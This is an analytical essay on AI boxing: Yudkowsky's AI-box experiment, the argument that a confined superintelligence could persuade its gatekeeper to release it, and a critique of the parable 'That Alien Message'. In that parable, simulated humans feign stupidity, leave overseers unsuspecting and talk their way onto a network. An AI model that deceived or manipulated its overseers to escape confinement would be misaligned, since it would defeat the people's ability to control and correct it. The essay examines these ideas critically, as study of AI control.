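# Yudkowsky's "That Alien Message" and the AI-box experiment: can a confined superintelligence talk its way out?

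## The proposal to box an AI, and the claim that talk alone can open the box

AI boxing is the proposal to run a powerful artificial intelligence on an isolated computer, so that people can study it or ask it questions without giving it the means to do harm. One worry is that the AI might find a flaw in the hardware or software that confines it. In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, raised another. Somebody has to talk to the AI, and he argued that an AI far more intelligent than any human could persuade that person to let it out. He tested this in text chats that he called the AI-box experiment, playing the AI himself with people who were sure they would refuse to release it. His 2008 short story "That Alien Message" returns to the subject, with humanity as the mind in the box.

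Here, a *box* is a computer system cut off from the world except for channels its builders chose. The *boxed mind* is the intelligence inside, whether that is an AI, a person playing one, or the humans of the story. The *gatekeeper* is the person who talks to the boxed mind and can release it. An *answer channel* is any route by which the boxed mind can knowingly send messages to people outside, such as a text terminal. People can also watch a mind that doesn't know it is being observed, but that alone doesn't give it an answer channel. A *superintelligence*, called a "transhuman AI" in the 2002 texts, is a mind far more capable than any human.

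### Build it, seal it, question it

The dispute took place on two mailing lists. Extropians was a forum for transhumanists, who hope to use technology to go beyond the limits of human biology, and SL4 was a smaller list about superhuman intelligence and its consequences. Yudkowsky signed his messages as a research fellow of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He wanted researchers to make an AI "Friendly", meaning safe and good for people by design, before they switched it on.

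Yudkowsky (2002), in *Re: AI-Box Experiments*, a message of 7 July, wrote that supporters of boxing planned to make the AI first, then keep it confined until it "convinces us that it's Friendly". They intended to open the box eventually, and they would decide whether to do so by talking to the AI.

Others on the lists thought more about limiting an AI's resources than about confining it. In an Extropians thread of October 2000, James Rogers, quoted in a reply by Fabulich (2000), *Re: Let's hear Eugene's ideas*, wrote that no argument had yet convinced him that controlled growth of an AI was infeasible. He reasoned that an AI has to obey the same physics and mathematics as everyone else. If the safety measures were not ready when the AI arrived, its builders could put hard limits on its resources until they were, and he thought even a constrained AI would be extraordinarily useful. This position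 is more careful than the one Yudkowsky attacked, because a tight enough limit on resources might keep the AI from becoming much cleverer than its guards.

### Forerunners

The problem is decades older than the AI-box experiment. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good predicted that an "ultraintelligent machine" would be the last invention humans ever need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Under that condition, people would rely on the machine's own advice about how to control it.

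In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) quoted Good and credited the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler with the idea of confinement. By Vinge's account, Drexler held that people could surround superhuman machines with rules or physical barriers, then examine their results and use them safely. The credit needs some qualification, because the sealed laboratories that Drexler (1986) discusses in *Engines of Creation*, at the end of chapter 11 and in chapter 12, are meant to contain assemblers, molecular machines that could build copies of themselves. AI appears in those pages mostly as an aid to the defence. Drexler imagines automated engineers that work a million times faster than human ones and design shields against every physically possible threat. He adds that AI systems can probably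 control other AI systems.

Vinge used the same factor of a million to argue that confinement is "intrinsically impractical." He asked the reader to imagine being locked in a house with a limited data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. He had little doubt that, over some years of the prisoner's time, the prisoner could come up with "helpful advice" that would happen to set him free.

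If the prisoner thinks a million times faster than the masters, a year for the prisoner is about 32 seconds for them. If a master takes ten seconds to read a line and answer it, the prisoner has nearly four months to compose the next one. But five years of the prisoner's time then contain less than three minutes of conversation, so speed gives the prisoner time to think but almost no new information about the masters. Vinge's confidence therefore depends on an unstated assumption that the prisoner already knows what sort of creature the masters are. A human prisoner of human masters would know this, but whether an AI would is a separate question, which came up on the Extropians list nine years later.

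Vinge thought speed was the lesser part of the danger. He called a human-equivalent mind that runs faster "weakly superhuman" and used "strong superhumanity" for a mind of a better kind, since a thousand years of a dog's thinking might never produce one human insight. If a fast but ordinary mind could get out, a better one presumably could too.

### The persuasion argument

Yudkowsky's own argument is short. It has three premises, none of them about hardware.

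Proponents of boxing plan to talk to the AI, both to test whether it is safe and to get useful work from it, such as cures for diseases. Without answers from the AI, that plan would almost undeniably fail. A box might still be useful without conversation, since researchers might learn a good deal by watching an AI they never speak to.

Anyone who talks to a boxed AI is open to its influence. A gatekeeper who refused every request could never be talked into releasing a dangerous AI, but would also keep a Friendly AI locked up forever. The plan therefore needs a gatekeeper who can be persuaded, and it works only if an unsafe AI can't persuade the gatekeeper. Yudkowsky noted on the web page of rules for his experiment that a gatekeeper has no way of knowing whether an AI that seems honest is honest.

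The argument depends most on its last premise, that a much more capable mind can find words a human cannot foresee. Yudkowsky hedged this premise, claiming that a mind both faster and better than a human one could "probably" take over a person through a text-only terminal. Even if the words would be unforeseeable, the conclusion also requires that some words would move this particular gatekeeper, and that the boxed mind can find them with the time and knowledge it has. People do change their minds in conversation, sometimes about things they had sworn never to reconsider, so such words plausibly exist for many gatekeepers, but the premises don't show that they exist for all.

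If the premises hold, the human guard is the weak point. As Yudkowsky put it, "Humans are not secure." Spending money on the box does not help, because the AI would persuade the guard through the one channel that the builders left open on purpose.

People on the SL4 mailing list also discussed a milder version of the argument, in which the AI needs no uncanny power over minds. Suppose the AI is always pleasant, and everyone who consults it comes away richer, happier or cured of something. Soon those people, and others who have heard about them, will demand more access than the box allows. The gatekeeper then faces pressure from investors, patients and perhaps a government, without the AI ever having to ask them for help. This seems more believable than uncanny persuasion, though it requires many people to consult the AI over a long period and a gatekeeper who is accountable to them.

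A contributor to *The AI Box Experiment*, a thread on the forum of the role-playing game *Eclipse Phase*, passed on a colleague's counterexample of real prisoners. Many presumably argue for their release, and prisons still hold them. This is evidence against the idea that talk ordinarily wears guards down, but it is weaker evidence against Yudkowsky's claim, because prisoners are not vastly cleverer than their guards. Another difference favours boxing. A prison guard usually has no authority to free anyone, whereas Yudkowsky's rules give the gatekeeper the power and the right to decide alone. Builders of a real box could split that authority among several people, or withhold it from whoever talks to the AI. Yudkowsky listed committees of gatekeepers among the variants that others might test. They would make the AI's task harder, though nobody could tell by how much from the argument alone.

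### "I can't imagine anything"

In *AI-Box Experiments*, Yudkowsky (2002) announced his first games to the Extropians list on 6 July with a short dialogue. Person1 proposes running an AI on sealed hardware with a single communications channel to the programmers. Person2 answers that this might work for an AI less intelligent than a human, but that a transhuman AI would just convince the programmers to release it.

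Person1 first says they do not *see how* an AI could get itself let out just by talking. In the next reply Person1 says there is "no chance" of it, but the reason they give is still that they can't imagine what the AI might say. Person1 has gone from describing the limits of their own imagination to making a claim about what is possible.

Person1 claims that no possible text on the terminal could persuade them to release the AI, but bases this claim only on the texts they can think of. This is a fair method against an opponent of ordinary ability, because Person1 can think of most of what such an opponent might try. It is a poor method against a superintelligence, because the texts that matter are, by assumption, largely ones that would never have occurred to Person1. Person1 would therefore probably fail to think of a winning argument whether or not one exists.

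This undermines Person1's confidence without establishing Person2's. That nobody can rule out a winning argument is no evidence that there is one.

Person1 then makes a better reply: "I can always just say no." A beginner at chess will lose to a master without foreseeing how, but the beginner has to keep moving until the rules end the game, whereas a gatekeeper can keep typing "no". Person2 had already answered this point one line earlier, with "It would make you want to let it out." On this view the gatekeeper can still refuse but no longer wants to. Whether conversation can do that to someone who resolved beforehand to refuse is an empirical question that further argument will not settle, so Person2 offers to test it in a conversation of at least two hours, with ten dollars to the gatekeeper if the AI stays in.

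In a message the next day, Yudkowsky said the exercise was meant to prove wrong the people who could not imagine being convinced to let the AI out. This aim is modest, because a single gatekeeper who was certain of refusing and then let the AI out would be enough to show that such certainty is unreliable. Showing that a superintelligence would nearly always win would take much more evidence.

### Learning, persuading and acting

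Arguments about boxing tend to combine three claims: that a boxed AI can learn enough about its guards to know what would persuade them, that it can persuade them to let it out, and that release, or even just a network connection, would let it act on the world in ways people cannot undo. Someone could reasonably accept any one of these claims and doubt the others, and the evidence for each is of a different kind.

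Colin Hales, another subscriber to Extropians, disputed the claim about learning. He wrote that an AI that understood its jailer well enough to argue its way out "would never be in the bottle in the first ...", because such understanding comes from contact with people, and a properly sealed mind has had none. In a follow-up, *RE: AI-Box Experiments*, he added that one can put arithmetic into the bottle, but a mind without sensory input can no more come to understand people than someone can learn what sex is like by reading dictionaries.

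Yudkowsky replied in the same thread that he mostly agreed, but he expected other people to argue for a larger box, such as a sealed laboratory, or for training the AI on the outside world first and boxing it later. Companies now make language models in roughly this last way, training them on an enormous quantity of human writing before any attempt to confine them. The claim about learning needs little defence for an AI trained like that, but a lot for one raised in Hales's bottle. The relevant evidence for the bottled AI is calculation of how much a given amount of data can reveal, and to how good a reasoner, together with thought experiments such as "That Alien Message". Role-played games have no bearing on it, because the person playing the AI has spent a lifetime among humans and draws on that experience.

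If a human playing the AI in an AI-box game can persuade a determined gatekeeper, a superintelligence presumably could too, and it might succeed even where the human fails. Wins by the AI player therefore support the claim made by Yudkowsky's side much more than losses undermine it, which makes the claim hard to refute by playing. Yudkowsky called his own results "strictly anecdotal evidence". Controlled trials, in which researchers measure how far a conversation with an AI shifts people's opinions, have the sample sizes and comparison groups that the games lack. Their weakness is that changing someone's opinion about taxes or vaccines is very different from getting them to make a decision they promised in advance not to make.

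Yudkowsky's rules deliberately leave out an AI's ability to act. The AI player wins only if the gatekeeper voluntarily decides to release the AI. Getting the gatekeeper to accept blueprints for a nanotechnological device or grant a supposedly one-way internet connection does not count, even though Yudkowsky thought a real AI could obviously use either to escape. Vinge's prisoner, whose masters inadvertently free it by following its helpful advice, would have lost under these rules. The games therefore provide no information about what a released AI could do. Rogers's remark about physics applies here, since an AI that has left its box still needs computers to run on and time to get anything done. Evidence about what a released AI could do comes from computer security and from what real AI systems have done once connected to a network. How those systems were connected also matters, because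 if their developers connected them from the start, no gatekeeper had to be persuaded.

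## What happens in "That Alien Message"

Yudkowsky (2008) published *That Alien Message* on 22 May, in a long series of blog posts about how to reason well. It is a short story with an essay in the middle. Most of it doesn't mention a box, and some commenters said they had almost finished before they realised it was about AI.

### The flickering stars

The story takes place on an Earth where gene selection has raised the average IQ to 140 on today's scale. One person in a thousand is a potential Einstein, instead of one in a million, and schools teach calculus in sixth grade. One day some of the stars begin to change brightness, one at a time, 1.005 seconds apart. Each brightens or dims by a factor of exactly 256. The stars are scattered around the galaxy at different distances from Earth, so something must have timed each change separately for the light to arrive at even intervals. Telescopes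 in high orbits see a less regular pattern, which confirms that the target is Earth.

Most people take the flicker for a binary message. More careful thinkers object that anyone who could do this to stars could have used a big flashlight if they simply wanted to talk. Some warn that the data might be harmful, but people post it on the Internet anyway, reasoning that nothing would protect them from a sender this powerful if it meant them harm.

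The message turns out to be very repetitive. It falls into groups of 32 bits, each made of four smaller groups of eight, and neighbouring groups differ in only a few bits. After about five hours it begins nearly to repeat itself, at bit 16,385, which is one more than 512 × 32. So people lay the groups out in rows of 512. The 513th group then sits directly below the first and differs from it by only six bits, much as a point in a photograph usually resembles the points around it. Four numbers for each point suggest a colour picture made by creatures with four primary colours. But the groups change less along the rows than down the columns, which is odd for an ordinary flat picture. The stars stop after 256 rows, when Earth has received

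256 × 512 × 32 = 4,194,304 bits.

At 1.005 seconds per bit, that takes about 49 days. As a computer file it would come to half a megabyte.

Scientists study the grid for years, and two explanations survive. One is that the grid is a projection of objects in a five-dimensional space, with three dimensions of one kind and two of another ("3+2"). The other is that it encodes a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change step by step according to a fixed rule. To guard against theories that merely fit the data they were made from, someone occasionally shows a group of brilliant students only the first 32 rows and checks how well their theories predict the other 224. The students arrive at the same two explanations and find nothing better.

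Ten years after the First Grid, the stars start flickering again. The first 128 bits of the Second Grid are enough to decide between the theories, because they fit small movements of the objects in the 3+2 space and look nothing like the next step of any of the leading automata. Physicists begin to write laws of motion for the objects. When the Third Grid comes after another ten years, they see for the first time how the movements themselves change, and they have to revise the laws heavily. The Fourth Grid adds little, and the next three look almost exactly as predicted.

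At this point Yudkowsky interrupts the story to give its moral, that even Einstein came nowhere near using his observations efficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple on a webcam would have thought of general relativity by the third frame. The plot can't show whether he is right, since he decides what his physicists discover.

### The senders' mistake

Thousands of years later, grids are still arriving. Some of the objects in them extend tentacles to move other objects and arrange more tentacles into signs. The senders are trying to teach humanity the word "rock".

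Humanity concludes that the senders have badly underestimated it and are probably not very bright. Evolutionary psychologists try to explain how such slow-witted creatures could have built a technological civilisation. Their best guess is that the aliens evolved asexually, with occasional exchanges of genes and brain content. The physics of the 3+2 universe seems to allow much more powerful computers than Earth's, and people become fairly sure that their own universe is a simulation running on one of them. Humanity is therefore confined in a box, with the aliens as its gatekeepers.

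Humanity decides not to look for bugs in the simulation because doing so might accidentally shut humanity down. It starts planning how to persuade the aliens to let it out, which it expects to be fairly easy, and agrees to pretend to be stupid so that the aliens don't notice their mistake. The plan has to wait because nobody on Earth can reply to the aliens yet.

The aliens take about a million years to explain how to signal back. By then most humans are in cryonic suspension, and nine supergeniuses at a time run the planet. They are clones from a line that works well together, and computer safeguards monitor them. Whenever people try to build a powerful AI or a nanotechnological device, it melts. Yudkowsky says he needs this rule, at least for the AI, to keep flesh-and-blood humans in the story. Once they can reply, the humans learn how the aliens think and persuade them to grant access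 to the alien equivalent of the Internet.

Humanity then studies the aliens' science and finds ways to act directly in the outer world. The aliens never suspect anything, and all of this takes three days in their time.

### Who stands for whom

The humans stand for a boxed AI and the aliens for the people who built it. The flickering stars are the AI's camera feed, and each grid is one frame of video. The lesson about the rock is a programmer's first attempt to teach the AI a word.

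A reader named Thomas asked in the comments whether the people of Earth were collectively the AI. The reply was that he was close, but they are only "a fraction as smart/quick" as the AI the parable is about. The essay in the middle of the parable supports this reading. Yudkowsky writes there that nothing his humans do begins to approach the limits set by Solomonoff induction, an idealised, uncomputable method that weighs every computable explanation of the data by its simplicity. He means the humans as a lower bound, since a real superintelligence could get out more easily than they could.

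The next day, in *My Childhood Role Model*, Yudkowsky explained why he had written about humans in the box instead of a superintelligence. He expected readers to picture a superintelligence as a "ghost in a box" that knew only what someone had told it. They would assume it couldn't interpret a flat picture because nobody had told it how. With humans in the box, readers would use their own ingenuity on the problem.

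In the same post, Yudkowsky considered whether a single superintelligence could do the work of the story's whole civilisation. He reasoned that if an important insight takes five minutes, a thinker who sleeps eight hours a night has time for 5,760 of them a month. Humans come nowhere near this, which he attributed to brains that evolved for hunting and for arguing over shares of the meat. The arithmetic is correct, but it counts only time, and a mind with plenty of time could still run out of data or useful ideas. Yudkowsky also mentioned that the discoveries in the story were the ones that occurred to him as he wrote it, but he was also inventing the puzzle, so this doesn't show that such discoveries would be easy.

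A drawback of using humans as stand-ins is that they already know a lot about the world. They have handled rocks, watched animals and lived among other minds. A commenter called Caledonian argued that this is the only reason they can make sense of the grids, and that an Einstein alone in a fast computer with one frame per decade would go mad and die. The humans have never met an alien, but they reason about aliens from what they know of evolution and psychology on Earth. The story is therefore a poor answer to Colin Hales, who had argued that a properly sealed mind could never come to understand its jailers. Another commenter pointed out that an AI with even read-only Internet access would have all of humanity's accumulated knowledge, so the comparison roughly holds. But it fails for Hales's sealed AI, which would have no such knowledge.

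Putting humans in the box also leads readers to side with the prisoners. A commenter called RI asked how moral it would have been to make half a billion years' worth of minds conform to the wishes of a few "primitive rock fans". Yudkowsky agreed that it would be immoral, and answered that a Friendly AI should not be a person. Another commenter, Unknown, doubted that the humans would want to harm their simulators and expected them to cooperate. Yudkowsky never explains why humanity wants to get out or what it does with its freedom. Most readers won't notice the gap, because they would not want to live at the mercy of careless strangers either. An AI need not share that feeling, so anyone who thinks it would try to escape has to argue for that separately.

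### Sixty billion to one

Yudkowsky gives the length of the story by both clocks, as half a billion years on Earth and three days for the aliens. If an alien day feels about as long to an alien as a day does to a human, the ratio is

(5 × 10⁸ years × 365.25 days per year) ÷ 3 days ≈ 6 × 10¹⁰.

The humans live and think about sixty billion times faster than their guards, so more than 1,900 years pass on Earth for each second outside. The other durations in the story convert as follows.

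| Stage of the story | Time on Earth | Time for the aliens |
|---|---|---|
| One bit | 1.005 seconds | 17 picoseconds |
| The whole first grid | 49 days | 69 microseconds |
| From one grid to the next | 10 years | 5 milliseconds |
| Waiting for a way to reply | about 1 million years | 9 minutes |
| Learning the aliens' psychology and persuading them | 3.5 million years | 30 minutes |
| Working out the network's protocols | 580,000 years | 5 minutes |
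| Everything | 500 million years | 3 days |

The humans' decades of work on physics in the first half of the story take up only a few consecutive frames from the aliens' camera, which takes nearly two hundred a second. If an alien needs ten seconds to read a line and answer it, the humans have about nineteen thousand years to write their next one. Vinge's prisoner, who thought a million times faster than his masters, would have nearly four months in the same ten seconds.

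However fast the humans think, the conversation lasts only half an hour, a quarter of the two-hour minimum Yudkowsky set for his role-played AI-box test. At ten seconds an exchange, that allows about 180 exchanges. The humans have little else besides these and some hundred thousand frames of video to help them work out how to influence an alien mind.

One commenter thought these figures undercut the story's moral. Humanity learns the laws of an alien universe from three frames but little more than how to say "rock" from the next hundred thousand, and by the commenter's estimate it takes about three million years in all to get network access. The objection is a good one, because a boxed mind that wants to talk its way out depends mainly on knowledge of its guards, which humanity in the story gains much more slowly than knowledge of physics.

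The waiting, the persuasion and the network protocols take up about three quarters of an hour of alien time. Thinking fast doesn't speed up anything outside the box, so what the humans do after they have access takes the remaining 71-plus hours, or some 495 million years on Earth. Yudkowsky writes that a hundred million people pass through the nine-person crew in the meantime, which comes to about 45 years of service each if that figure covers the whole half billion years.

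Yudkowsky later used a much smaller ratio. In a March 2023 article for TIME, he asked readers to imagine an alien civilisation "thinking at millions of times human speeds" and confined, at first, to computers. At a factor of one million, three days outside are about 8,200 years inside, and the half-hour of persuasion is 57 years. A webcam that takes thirty frames a second would deliver a new frame about every nine hours, while the physicists in the story wait ten years between frames. Having 57 years to prepare for a half-hour conversation would still be an enormous advantage, but about sixty thousand times smaller than the one in the story.

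### What Yudkowsky takes for granted

Yudkowsky never argues for the speed gap. One commenter on *That Alien Message* called the gap "completely unrealistic" but accepted the point that machine minds need not develop at a human pace. The aliens own the computer, so they could presumably slow it down, or stop it between messages to examine what was going on inside. James Rogers had suggested hard limits on an AI's resources eight years earlier, and the aliens apparently set none that matter. They also have no earlier, less intelligent simulation to learn from. Another commenter expected real AI to overtake humans much more gradually, which would give its builders some practice.

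The humans' discipline is just as remarkable. At the start of the story they can't even keep possibly dangerous data off the Internet. Later the whole species agrees to leave the simulation's bugs alone and play dumb, and for millions of years nobody defects or tries to warn the aliens. One reader called this an "unworkable unanimous strategy". Freezing most of the population and leaving nine compatible clones in charge makes the agreement easier to keep, though people first have to agree to be frozen. The need for unanimity is a bigger problem for the story than for the parable, because a single AI has nobody to coordinate with. It would matter for the parable too if the box held many AIs, any of which might inform on the rest.

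The guards suspect nothing. They run an entire universe on their own machine and apparently either never look inside it or can't understand what they see. Phillip Huggan, another commenter, thought real guards could do far better, and proposed monitoring laboratories, communications and supercomputers for signs of an escaping AI. One reply was that such defences are no safer against something that can out-think their designers than Internet firewalls are against determined hackers. This mostly repeats the claim in dispute. A more useful reply was that people won't pay for elaborate precautions until someone has proved them necessary, by which time it is too late. That is a prediction about how companies and governments behave, so it can be checked against their record.

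The story gives the persuasion less attention than any of this. The dispute on the mailing lists was about whether a boxed mind could persuade its guards to let it out, and the story covers this in half a sentence, in which the humans "oh-so-carefully persuade" the aliens to connect them. Yudkowsky doesn't give the argument they use, and no alien objects or refuses. It is hard to see how he could have written the scene, since he would have needed words that work on a kind of mind he had made up. But a reader who doubted that talk can open a box will find no reason in the story to change their mind. The humans also obtain only a network connection, which would not have won the game for the AI player under Yudkowsky's own rules.

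Some of Yudkowsky's choices make things harder for the humans. They can't build an AI to help them, their data arrives at about one bit per second, and they can't run experiments on the outside world for a million years. A real AI would probably face none of these restrictions.

### What a story like this can establish

Yudkowsky had warned against arguing from stories seven months earlier, in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007). One of his complaints was that stories don't use probability distributions, so a novelist has to choose what happens even where a forecaster could say "I don't know". He illustrated this with a parody whose hero carries a titanium sword with 30% probability, an iron crowbar with 20% and a mysterious black disc with 45%. In an ordinary story the author picks one of these, then makes many more such choices, and readers come to think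 of the whole chain as a single possibility.

"That Alien Message" is a chain of this kind. Suppose, for illustration, that the speed gap, the discipline, the unsuspecting guards and the successful persuasion each had an independent, even chance of holding in some real case. The chance of all four holding would be one in sixteen, but that is only the chance of an escape that needs all four. Other ways out of a box may need fewer of them, and a single story can't show how many there are or how likely they are.

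Stories are better at correcting a failure of imagination. One commenter argued that this one is useful mainly against people who conclude that something is false because they can't easily think how it could be true. Person1 in Yudkowsky's 2002 dialogue makes this mistake about persuasion. Readers of the story can picture a prisoner that hides its intelligence and has thousands of years to think between its guard's sentences. They should be slower to assume that the guard is safe because little data gets through or because the prisoner seems simple-minded. The story gives them much less help in imagining what the prisoner would say.

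The plot depends on both the humans' speed and the aliens' willingness to be persuaded. If the humans thought no faster than the aliens, they would have half an hour to understand an unknown species and win it over, which would be absurd unless they were also vastly cleverer. If they kept their speed but the aliens refused to connect them to anything, they might have waited for as long as the computer ran.

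The bluntest objection came from a commenter called bambi, who summarized the lesson as saying that people would be in danger if they built something as smart as billions of very smart people, ran it a hundred trillion times faster than a human, gave it a vast virtual universe to develop in and then paid no attention to it. That speed is more than a thousand times too high, but the objection is just as strong at the correct figure of sixty billion. The reply was that the summary was right and anyone who builds an AI with "such absurd resources" will lose, but that people who avoid doing so are not necessarily safe, just as being unable to simulate the solar system doesn't make them immune to nuclear weapons.

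The reply is logically correct, since "if A, then B" does not imply "if not A, then not B". But it also means that the story is evidence only about the extreme case, and nobody has proposed building anything like that. To apply the story to a more modest AI, we would need to know how far the advantage can shrink before an ordinary guard can hold out. Yudkowsky thinks better thinking makes up for having less time, since the AI he has in mind is much cleverer than the humans in the story. He doesn't say how much cleverness makes up for how many years, so the story doesn't show whether 57 years of preparation would be enough.

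## Whether a mind could learn so much from so little data

In *That Alien Message*, Yudkowsky claims that a "Bayesian superintelligence" would think of general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple. A Bayesian reasoner gives every hypothesis a probability, then raises or lowers it according to how well the hypothesis predicted what came next. General relativity is Einstein's 1915 theory of gravity, in which matter curves space and time. Yudkowsky adds that the superintelligence might even guess the theory from one frame, if that frame showed a bent blade of grass.

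The claim matters for boxing because builders might hope to keep a boxed mind ignorant by showing it very little. Yudkowsky was answering people who had told him that there is a theoretical limit on how much anyone can deduce from finite data. He agreed, but pointed out that a finite limit can still be very high, as with the power output of a supernova.

### The ideal reasoner and its limit

Yudkowsky uses Solomonoff induction, which the American researcher Ray Solomonoff devised in the 1960s, to say where the limit lies. The method treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about where the data come from. A program *n* bits long starts with a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so each extra bit halves its weight. As data arrive, the method discards every program whose output doesn't match them, and it predicts the next bit by taking a weighted average of the remaining programs' predictions. If one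 law of physics takes 100 bits more to write down than another, it starts out about 10³⁰ times less probable.

No computer can do this. It would have to run every program, including those that run forever without producing anything, and no general method can pick those out in advance.

Yudkowsky's limit is that one more bit of data cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. To see why, suppose that hypotheses with a total probability of *p* predict that the next bit will be 1, and the rest predict 0. With probability *p* the bit is 1 and eliminates the other 1 − *p*. Otherwise it is 0 and eliminates *p*. The average loss is

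p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p),

which is largest when *p* is one half, and then equals one half. A surprising bit can eliminate much more than that, but nobody can count on being surprised. If 99% of the probability was already on 1, the average loss is only about 2%.

Repeated halving narrows down hypotheses very quickly. Eliminating half of the remaining hypotheses each day reduces a billion equally likely ones to one in 30 days, while eliminating only a quarter each day takes 73. Even a billion billion hypotheses would take just 60 days of halving. The First Grid in the story has 4,194,304 bits. If each bit eliminated half of the remaining hypotheses, the grid could single out one hypothesis even if the number of hypotheses had more than a million digits.

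Real data fall far short of this, for reasons Yudkowsky himself gives. A redundant message carries no more information than its compressed version, and video is very redundant. A bit also carries no information about anything it has exactly zero correlation with. On a day when all billion hypotheses predict the same thing, even an observer who reasons perfectly eliminates none of them.

### Three frames of a falling apple

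A webcam that takes 30 frames a second takes its third frame 1/15 of a second after its first. If the apple starts to fall at the first frame, it has by then fallen

½ × 9.81 m/s² × (1/15 s)² ≈ 0.022 m,

or about 2 cm. Suppose the picture covers a metre from top to bottom in 1,080 rows of pixels. The apple then moves about 24 pixels, which is easy to see.

General relativity changes Newton's answer by a fraction of about *gR*/*c*², where *g* is the acceleration of the fall, *R* the Earth's radius and *c* the speed of light. That is 7 × 10⁻¹⁰, or nearly one part in a billion. A billionth of 2 cm is a fifth of the width of a hydrogen atom and tens of millions of times smaller than a pixel. Even a perfect camera wouldn't help much, because the correction looks like gravity of a very slightly different strength, and the superintelligence doesn't know beforehand how strong gravity should be.

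A Bayesian reasoner compares the two theories like this:

odds after the video = odds before the video × (probability of the video if Einstein is right ÷ probability of the video if Newton is right).

The fraction in brackets is almost exactly 1, so the odds between Einstein's theory and Newton's barely change. The claim therefore depends on the prior, the probabilities the superintelligence gave to the theories before it saw anything.

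The video also provides little evidence for Newton's law of gravitation. Three positions of the apple give only one value for its acceleration, and a parabola fits any three such points, so a fourth frame is needed to check that the acceleration is constant. Under Newton's law, the pull also weakens with the square of the distance, but over 2 cm near the Earth's surface it changes by only seven parts in a billion, which is again too small to see. A constant downward pull fits the frames just as well and is simpler to describe.

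None of this refutes Yudkowsky, who says only that general relativity would be "a hypothesis under direct consideration" and perhaps not the dominant one. But his claim depends on what "consideration" means. A reasoner that used Solomonoff induction would have every computable theory on its list before it saw any video, and in that sense the claim would be true of any video at all. For the apple to matter, the three frames have to narrow that list to a short one that includes general relativity. They can do part of this by eliminating theories in which objects don't persist or don't move smoothly. Whether general relativity then makes the short list depends on how simple it is.

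### How simple is general relativity?

Yudkowsky argues that general relativity is simple on the grounds that the physics of our universe is "not that complicated in an absolute sense" and that the mathematician Bernhard Riemann had invented the necessary geometry before Einstein needed it. Some readers who agreed with him added that Newton's theory may look simpler mainly because schools teach flat space first, and that a mind equally familiar with curved geometry might find flat space just as complicated to specify. They also pointed out that Solomonoff induction penalises a theory for the length of its description, so the difficulty of solving Einstein's equations on a computer doesn't count against his theory.

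On the other hand, Newton's law takes far fewer symbols to write out, and anyone programming a falling apple would use neither theory, only a constant acceleration. Einstein also already had special relativity, which grew out of the theory of light and electricity, and he needed a theory of gravity compatible with it. General relativity looks natural to someone with that problem, but I expect it would look much less natural to a mind that had only seen an apple fall 2 cm.

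A hypothesis that explains a video also has to reproduce the pixels, which means describing the apple, the light, the camera and the background as well as the law of gravity. Describing the scene probably takes many more bits than describing the laws. A program with quite wrong physics but a shorter description of the scene could easily be shorter overall than one that uses Newton's or Einstein's laws.

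Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, draws a different conclusion from Yudkowsky about how little data Einstein had. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) argues that Einstein had too little data to arrive at general relativity by generalising from observations. He needed abduction, the invention of a new explanation, and Zahavy thinks that large language models, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, are structurally incapable of it. An ideal reasoner doesn't need abduction because it starts with every possible explanation. A real mind has to think of a theory before it can weigh it, and calculating how quickly evidence can halve the possibilities leaves out that work.

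### A physicist's objections

A computational physicist who writes as titotal argued in detail against the claim in April 2023, in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* The post attributes a stronger claim to Yudkowsky than his wording requires. On titotal's reading, the superintelligence would consider Newtonian gravity highly probable after three frames, and general relativity fairly probable after one picture of an apple and one of grass.

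titotal concedes that the first frames would teach it a great deal. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, marks near its centre shift more than marks near its edge, while some disappear on one side and new ones appear on the other. That is enough to suggest a solid object in three dimensions. But the returns soon shrink, since frame 2,001 of a video adds very little to the first two thousand.

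Under Newton's law, apples also attract each other, but too weakly for a webcam to detect. titotal considers two apples of 100 grams each, half a metre apart. The force between them is about 3 × 10⁻¹² newtons, whereas a gentle breeze pushes on an apple with about 0.02 newtons, billions of times more. With nothing else acting on them, each apple would move about a nanometre in ten seconds. (titotal's figure is about ten times smaller because of an arithmetic error, which doesn't affect the argument.) To measure such forces in the 1790s, Henry Cavendish needed heavy lead balls, a delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts. titotal argues more generally that an observer has to isolate one variable at a time, which a video of an apple doesn't do by accident.

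Newton's explanation would also seem far-fetched to a mind that had never heard of the Earth. It requires an unseen object about 10²⁵ times more massive than anything in the picture, with its centre millions of times farther away. titotal suggests simpler explanations, such as that the ground may exert a constant force on everything or that the camera may be on an accelerating spaceship.

The spaceship helps Yudkowsky's argument a little. Einstein started towards general relativity from the idea that someone in a closed lift can't tell gravity from acceleration, which would explain why all objects fall alike. A superintelligence that considered the spaceship as a possibility would be close to the same starting point. But Einstein still needed about eight years to get from there to the theory, even with nineteenth-century physics to help him. A video of a single apple also doesn't show that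 different objects fall alike.

The evidence that distinguished Einstein's theory of gravity from Newton's came from astronomy, and an apple in a room offers nothing comparable. Mercury's orbit turns about 43 arcseconds a century further than Newton's theory predicts, and starlight that grazes the Sun bends by 1.75 arcseconds, about a two-thousandth of a degree.

At the end of the post, titotal reveals that both of its pictures are computer graphics, and that the code behind them contains neither theory of gravity. A superintelligence that deduced general relativity from them would have been wrong about what produced them. Defenders of the claim replied that a real apple shows more than its path. Its highlights, shadows and coloured fringes depend on how light behaves, and the theory of light led Einstein to relativity. titotal answered that a webcam records only three totals at each point,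 for red, green and blue, which is much less information than a spectrum.

This last exchange seems to me to contain the most promising argument for Yudkowsky's side, though nobody has worked it through. So far, titotal is right that the three frames give no grounds for believing general relativity, but Yudkowsky may still be right that a good enough mind would think of it. titotal also grants that no real AI would have as little data as the hypothetical one.

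### From physics to the guards

To talk its way out, a boxed mind has to learn about people. Footage of a falling apple might have almost no correlation with a stranger's psychology, but Yudkowsky argues that even the tiniest correlation, across all the worlds that could have produced the data, conveys some information. Somebody built the camera, chose how many colours it records and pointed it at an apple, and each of these choices reflects a little of what they are like.

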